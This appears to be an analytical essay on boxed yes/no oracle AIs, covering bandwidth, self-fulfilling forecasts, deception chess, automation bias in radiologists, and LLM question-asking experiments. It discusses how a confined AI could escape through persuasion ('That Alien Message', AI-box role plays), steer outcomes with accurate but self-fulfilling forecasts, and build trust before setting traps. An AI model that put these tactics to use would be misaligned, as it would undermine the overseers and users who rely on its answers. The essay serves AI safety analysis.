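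People work out that the bits form a grid, and that the grid may be a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the same objects, and rules out a rival theory within 128 bits. A third grid corrects the laws of motion that physicists have inferred, and the next few bring hardly any surprises. Much later, people realize that the senders are rather slow-witted aliens who run our universe on a computer. Humanity studies their psychology, pretends to be stupid, talks them into granting internet access, and takes over their world, all in three days of the aliens' time.

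The humans in the story stand for an AI in a box. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a signal, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this limit is far higher than people suppose. A rough calculation supports him. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that would need infinite computing power, assigns a probability to every program that could have produced the data, with shorter programs getting more. A theory that takes 10,000 bits to write as a program starts with a probability of very roughly one in 2^10,000. If every bit of evidence halved the alternatives, 10,000 bits would single it out. The first grid has about 400 times as many bits, though much of it is repetitive, which reduces that margin considerably.

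His best-known claim in the story is harder to defend. He says that by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one. This seems possible, but the idea would come almost entirely from the superintelligence's own search for simple theories. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by only about one part in a billion, which a webcam can't detect, so the frames couldn't favour Einstein's theory over Newton's.

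The story applies to the questions people send a yes/no oracle. At one bit a character, about 42,000 typed questions of 100 characters each would carry as many bits as the first grid. The story offers much less support for the idea that a tiny output is enough to escape. Its humans succeed through conversation, and then through an internet connection that the aliens grant them. An oracle limited to yes and no would first have to get people to lift that restriction. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the humans are cleverer and faster than their captors, so their success isn't evidence that a real AI would succeed.

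### One number or many

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. He wanted AI to work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no stake in which one the driver takes. He called such a system a tool and distinguished it from an oracle that people keep in a box against its will.

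In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that an oracle built to make accurate predictions could be dangerous even if it had no goal of escaping, because it might make self-fulfilling predictions. Another thought this would happen only if someone built the system to weigh the effects of its own outputs, which would be an odd and complicated way to build a predictor. A third replied that a general predictor might do it by default, because its own past behaviour is part of the world it predicts and it has plenty of data about that behaviour. The second commenter partly conceded, saying that if the system began making self-fulfilling predictions, it would learn that it makes them and so might continue.

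They came closer to agreeing about bandwidth. The third commenter accepted that an oracle that outputs a single number was unlikely to be a big deal, but was less sure about one that outputs "lots and lots of numbers".

A single number can be harmless or harmful, depending on the question. Suppose an oracle publishes to depositors the probability that their bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, most of them leave their money where it is, and the bank does fail one time in ten. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99 times in 100. Both forecasts are accurate. Suppose also that the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. An oracle that chose its forecasts only to minimize this penalty would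 therefore publish 99% and bring down the bank, because the result is easier to predict when the forecast causes the failure.

A forecast to three significant figures holds about ten bits, but here the oracle chooses between only two accurate forecasts, which is one bit. The commenter's worry about many numbers also makes sense if we count this way, because with thirty such banks the oracle could choose among about a billion combinations of accurate forecasts and decide which parts of the banking system survive.

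One participant suggested a simple remedy. The oracle would predict what would happen if it handed over a blank sheet, privately work out what would happen if people read that prediction, and attach a warning if the two differed by more than some threshold. Like Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, this is meant to produce a forecast that people's reactions can't make true. If the bank would also fail one time in ten when depositors read nothing, the oracle would publish 10%. Depositors would stay calm and the two predictions would agree, so the oracle would attach no warning.

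### Who supplied the bits

A question and its answer both carry information, and the oracle controls only part of the answer. The table lists the number of bits in each case, assuming one bit per character of English, 100 characters for a short request, and 6,000 for a written-out plan or proposal. In the last row, the humans in *That Alien Message* take the oracle's place.

| Case | Bits the oracle receives | Bits in its answer | Bits it is free to choose |
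|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with a choice of two databases | about 100 | about 6,000 | 1 |
| "Undetermined" on ten proposals | about 60,000 | up to 16 | 4 |
| Which of two cures to test first | about 12,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast for one bank | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| First grid of the alien message | up to 4.2 million | 0 | 0 |

Gwern's plan is 6,000 times as long as the answer about the cures, yet the oracle has one bit of freedom in each. The danger differs because the scientist wrote down both cures and decided that he would accept either, whereas the oracle wrote the plan itself. The reviewers never noticed that the plan contained a choice between two databases, so nobody had compared them. Reviewers could recover some of that control by making the oracle write its plans in a fixed standard form, a remedy that Fischer raised for computer code. If the form specified the database, the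 oracle would lose its one bit of freedom.

When the options are in the question, people have to think of them, and the question gives the oracle more information. The scientist sends 12,000 bits about his laboratory's work and gets one back. After 350 such questions, he has sent as many bits as the first grid, with far less repetition. Resetting the oracle after each question, as Armstrong recommended, would stop it from combining the information.

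## Experiments: advice of a few bits to players and decision-makers

The thought experiments assumed that people act on a short answer. Experimenters can measure how far people do, and how much a few well-chosen bits change the result. Chess suits this work because programs already play far better than any person, so a weak player can take advice from a much more capable adviser.

### A few moves from a much stronger player

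Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, simulated chess players who cheat by taking a program's advice on only a few moves of a game. White and Black were both copies of Stockfish, a leading chess program, weakened to a rating of 1500, about the level of a person who is no longer a beginner. Only White got help, from Stockfish at its full rating of 3190, which is stronger than the world champion. By the usual rating formula, a 1500 player would score about one point in 17,000 games against the full-strength program. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average comes from a million games.

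Without help, White averaged 0.515. One strong move at a random point made no difference (0.512), and five strong moves at random points raised the average only to 0.585. The helper did far better when it could choose when to intervene.

Keren tried two ways of choosing when to step in. In the first, the helper looks at ten moves that White might make and ten of its own, estimates White's expected score after each, and steps in if its own moves are better by a fixed margin. With one move of help, the best margin was about 0.2, and White averaged 0.656. In the second, the helper also estimates, from 100,000 stored games, how much it could gain by waiting for a better opportunity, and steps in only if acting now is worth at least as much. White then averaged 0.705 with one move of help and 0.822 with two.

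Keren doesn't say how much information the advice conveys, but we can estimate it roughly. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits. If White makes 40 moves in a game, choosing when to speak adds about another 5.

| Help for White | Bits the helper is free to choose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.515 |
| One move, random moment | 5 | 0.512 |
| Five moves, random moments | 26 | 0.585 |
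| One move, helper picks the moment | 10 | 0.656 or 0.705 |
| Two moves, helper picks the moments | 20 | 0.762 or 0.822 |
| Three moves, helper picks the moments | 29 | 0.838 |
| Four moves, helper picks the moments | 37 | 0.907 |

The bit counts are upper limits on what the player learns. A player already torn between four good moves learns two bits from hearing which is best, rather than five. Ten bits of well-timed advice helped more than 26 bits without good timing. In most positions the weak player's own move is nearly as good as the helper's, so help at a random moment is usually wasted.

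A yes/no oracle can't interrupt, but a player could give it almost the same power by asking before every move, "Is there a much better move here than the one I plan?" After the first yes, he would find the better move by repeatedly halving the list of legal moves, which takes at most six more questions. In a 40-move game he would get at most 46 answers, which together carry only about ten bits because most of them are a no that he expected. If he could ask for help only once in the game, he would have to pick the moment himself. The result for random moments suggests that he would gain little unless he could tell which positions were critical.

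Keren also let the helper play a game twice, stepping in at once in one version and at the next opportunity in the other, and counted the better result. The average rose from 0.705 to 0.743, which he takes as a sign that better timing could gain more. Some of that rise is luck, because the programs play with some randomness and the better of two random results is higher on average than either one alone.

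People would probably gain less than programs do, because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. From equally promising positions, human players rated about 1500 on the website Lichess scored an average of 0.08 less than the program. Keren subtracts this gap and estimates that a person given one move of help would score about 0.63. He calls this estimate conservative, but it may be too high, because the gap was wider in the strongest positions, which are the kind that good help creates. From a position worth 0.75 at move 30, the program averaged 0.81 and people 0.64.

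In this experiment, an adviser far more capable than the player it advised used about ten bits to raise the player's score from an even 0.5 to 0.7. But the weak program always followed the advice, and the advice was meant to help it win. A helper designed to make it lose could presumably change the result at least as much with one move, since most positions have a losing move and few have a winning one. The rules of chess also supplied the list of 35 moves. An adviser on most other subjects would need many more bits to name an action that nobody had listed.

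### Advisers who may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a chess player's adviser may want him to lose. At the start of the game, the player gets either a friendly or a hostile oracle at random, both much better at chess than he is. He knows the odds but not which oracle he has. The odds are bad enough that he would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it, so he gains only if he can tell good advice from bad.

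The paper proposes this experiment but reports no games. Four programs (the player, the opponent and the two oracles) would learn by playing huge numbers of games. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested. This would show whether the advice influenced him. The main result would be a cut-off for the probability that the oracle is friendly, below which the player does best to ignore it. A cut-off of 40% would be worse news than one of 20% for anyone hoping to use an untrusted AI. Miller and colleagues also wanted to vary the length of the oracle's messages to measure how much protection a narrow channel gives.

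In one small puzzle, a great prize is behind one of many doors, a small prize is behind another, and the rest are empty. The player opens two doors, and an oracle suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle names the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because the player would gain more from the great prize than he could lose by being misled about the small one. If the first suggestion leads him to the great prize, he can therefore trust the second.

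Suppose another door now hides a trap that goes off only if he opens that door second, and that the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will then give him the great prize first in order to send him into the trap. A friendly oracle's first answer can't prove that it is friendly, because a hostile one would give the same answer. This is a two-answer version of the trick in aiiixiii's sketch.

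People have since played a version with human advisers, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky. Three stronger players advise a weaker one, and two of the three are lying. In *Deception Chess*, Zane, the honest adviser, describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers around 1500 to 1600. Alex played against a program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. The four talked freely in an online chat for two and a half hours, and Alex won.

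Alex won without working out who was honest, and afterwards gave a 70% chance that it was aphyer, one of the liars. Both liars had given mostly good advice at first to build trust, but the program Alex was playing against collapsed before aphyer could exploit that trust. He thought 15 more moves would have been enough. At move 21, all three advisers privately thought the same queen move was best. Aphyer made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Analysis by a chess program later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved Alex from a serious blunder.

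Near the end, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended giving up some material to reach a simple winning position, but the others found this so suspicious that Alex refused. Miller and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that a friendly oracle may have to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player.

In the second game, a beginner took advice from players rated about 1900 and lost. One of the liars urged him to capture a piece, the honest adviser called the capture a horrible blunder, and the beginner, short of time, made it at once. The gap in skill was larger than in the first game, which may be why the liars did better. But the beginner also misread chess notation and didn't know that there were two liars. Zane organised only these two games, which are too few to separate these causes.

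Alex judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of one. With a yes/no oracle, he would have had to think of the moves himself or work through the list of legal ones. So these games are mainly evidence about advisers who can propose moves and argue for them. The advisers were also only somewhat better than Alex, whereas a program like Keren's helper could set traps that no player at his level would see in time.

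Yudkowsky won three of his five AI-box role plays, which are also evidence about free conversation. The person playing the AI can choose the subject, find out what worries the gatekeeper, and make offers or threats at any length. If a person can win that way, a much cleverer oracle that writes freely presumably could too.

We can learn very little from the AI-box experiments about an AI that answers only yes or no. Under that limit, Yudkowsky, who played the AI, could not have raised an argument unless the gatekeeper had included it in a question. A gatekeeper might ask, "Will people die if I keep you in?" and let the AI out after a yes, but the gatekeeper would have done most of the persuading.

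### Doctors and one-word judgements

Doctors who use AI to read scans often get something close to a yes/no answer, and several experiments have deliberately made that answer wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard seven-category scale, so a suggestion carried at most 2.8 bits. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

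| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects for so short a message, especially since the radiologists could see the mammogram throughout. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The ten correct suggestions play the same role as the long run of truthful answers in aiiixiii's sketch. Every radiologist saw those ten first, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the later trust.

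*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is closer to a pure yes/no test. Nine doctors read 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. On scans where the AI's marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers reported nothing unusual 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the change among inexperienced readers is too big to put down to chance.

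In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging saw either a correct or a deliberately wrong cancer risk estimate written by ChatGPT. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3% of 150 with a wrong one. They also chose the correct BI-RADS category less often with a wrong estimate (62.0% versus 72.7%), but a drop of that size could be chance. Early-stage trainees accounted for most of the decline in accuracy, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

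In all three experiments, the people best able to check the machine followed it least when it was wrong. This trend suggests, by extrapolation, that even very experienced doctors would be in the position of beginners with an oracle that knows far more than any doctor, because nobody could check its answers.

These results may also overstate the danger, because the doctors had no reason to suspect that the program wanted them to fail, unlike the judge, who knows what the prosecutor is after, or Alex, who knew that two advisers were lying. People warned about an untrustworthy oracle might follow it less. But the results may also understate the danger, because the wrong answers in these experiments weren't chosen to serve any goal. An oracle with its own goals could save its lies for when they would help it most, as Keren's helper saved its advice for the moves that mattered.

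They were also reading exercises, so no patient's treatment depended on the result. The twelve wrong suggestions in forty were many more than a hospital would accept in a real product, and people who saw that many errors in practice might stop trusting it.

### Language models that ask the questions

How much a yes/no oracle conveys also depends on the questioner, and researchers have tested language models in that role with versions of Twenty Questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities in at most 30 questions. Identifying one of 40 equally likely cities takes 5.32 bits. A second model answered the questions, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out, so the researchers could count the bits gained. Each questioner played 120 games with the list of remaining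 cities in view and 120 without it.

| Questioner | Sees the list | Finds the city | Average questions | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasons before asking | yes | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasons before asking | no | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | yes | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | no | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 |
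| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 |

A perfect questioner would average between 5.3 and 6.3 questions, including the one that names the city, so the best model came close when it could see the list. Without the list, it needed twice as many. These are small models, and larger ones would probably do better.

Qwen3-8B, playing without reasoning and without the list, gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits. By the third model's count, the answers had narrowed the 40 cities to one or two, yet Qwen3-8B named the right city in only 8% of its games. The third model may have wrongly ruled out some cities, but Qwen3-8B seems mostly to have failed to combine the answers it received.

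Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that the reasoning models considered and rejected. When the larger model could see the list, it chose the best of its own candidate questions only about a quarter of the time, and those best questions would have gained 1.40 bits on average. These results make the models look worse than they were, because the researchers scored each candidate using the right answer, which the model had no way to know. That scoring is also the only reason the average is above one bit.

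The yes/no rule seems to hinder a questioner more when nobody has listed the possibilities. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3 70B identify a physical object in at most 50 questions. It succeeded in 32.1% of games with yes/no questions only and in 39.4% when it could ask anything. The freer rule probably changed little about how the model played, since 94% of the questions they analysed were yes/no questions anyway. When they made it ask only open questions, such as what the object is made of, it succeeded in 97.4% of games.

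Part of the gap came from poor questions, because stopping the model from repeatedly asking the same type of question raised its success from 39.4% to 80.0%. The rest is the expected effect of limiting answers to yes or no. An open-ended answer like "It's shiny and metallic" carries more than one bit, and it can include information the questioner hadn't thought to ask for. Open-ended answers would also let an oracle with its own aims choose what to mention.

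Questioners also stop too soon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash problems with some facts missing, and let them ask for one fact at a time. In logic problems that needed two more facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true number hardly improved their choice of what to ask for. They often answered before they had enough information, although they solved the logic problems when given the missing facts. A yes/no oracle can warn a questioner that he is stopping too early only if he asks.

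In most of these experiments, the oracle is no more capable than the questioner. In the city game, the answering model was no larger than the models asking, and it only had to know some geography. The experiment by Rinberg and colleagues comes closer to testing a more capable oracle, because the small model Haiku put yes/no questions to the stronger Opus. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains, so Haiku wasn't held back by a lack of bits. On one algebra problem, Haiku checked every step of its working and Opus confirmed each one, but the solution was still wrong because Haiku had set the problem up wrongly and never asked about the setup. On another, Haiku learned from a single no that it had misread the phrase "10 times more", and it corrected its answer.

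When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, Haiku corrected 51.5% of the programming problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, up from 37.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the figure rose from 7.9% to 13.1%. But Opus is then no longer limited to ten bits, because Haiku also reads its questions. From a question such as "Does the program fail when the list is empty?", Haiku can learn where to look before it gets an answer. People who let a stronger oracle suggest the questions would get more help from it, but they would also be letting it choose what they think about.
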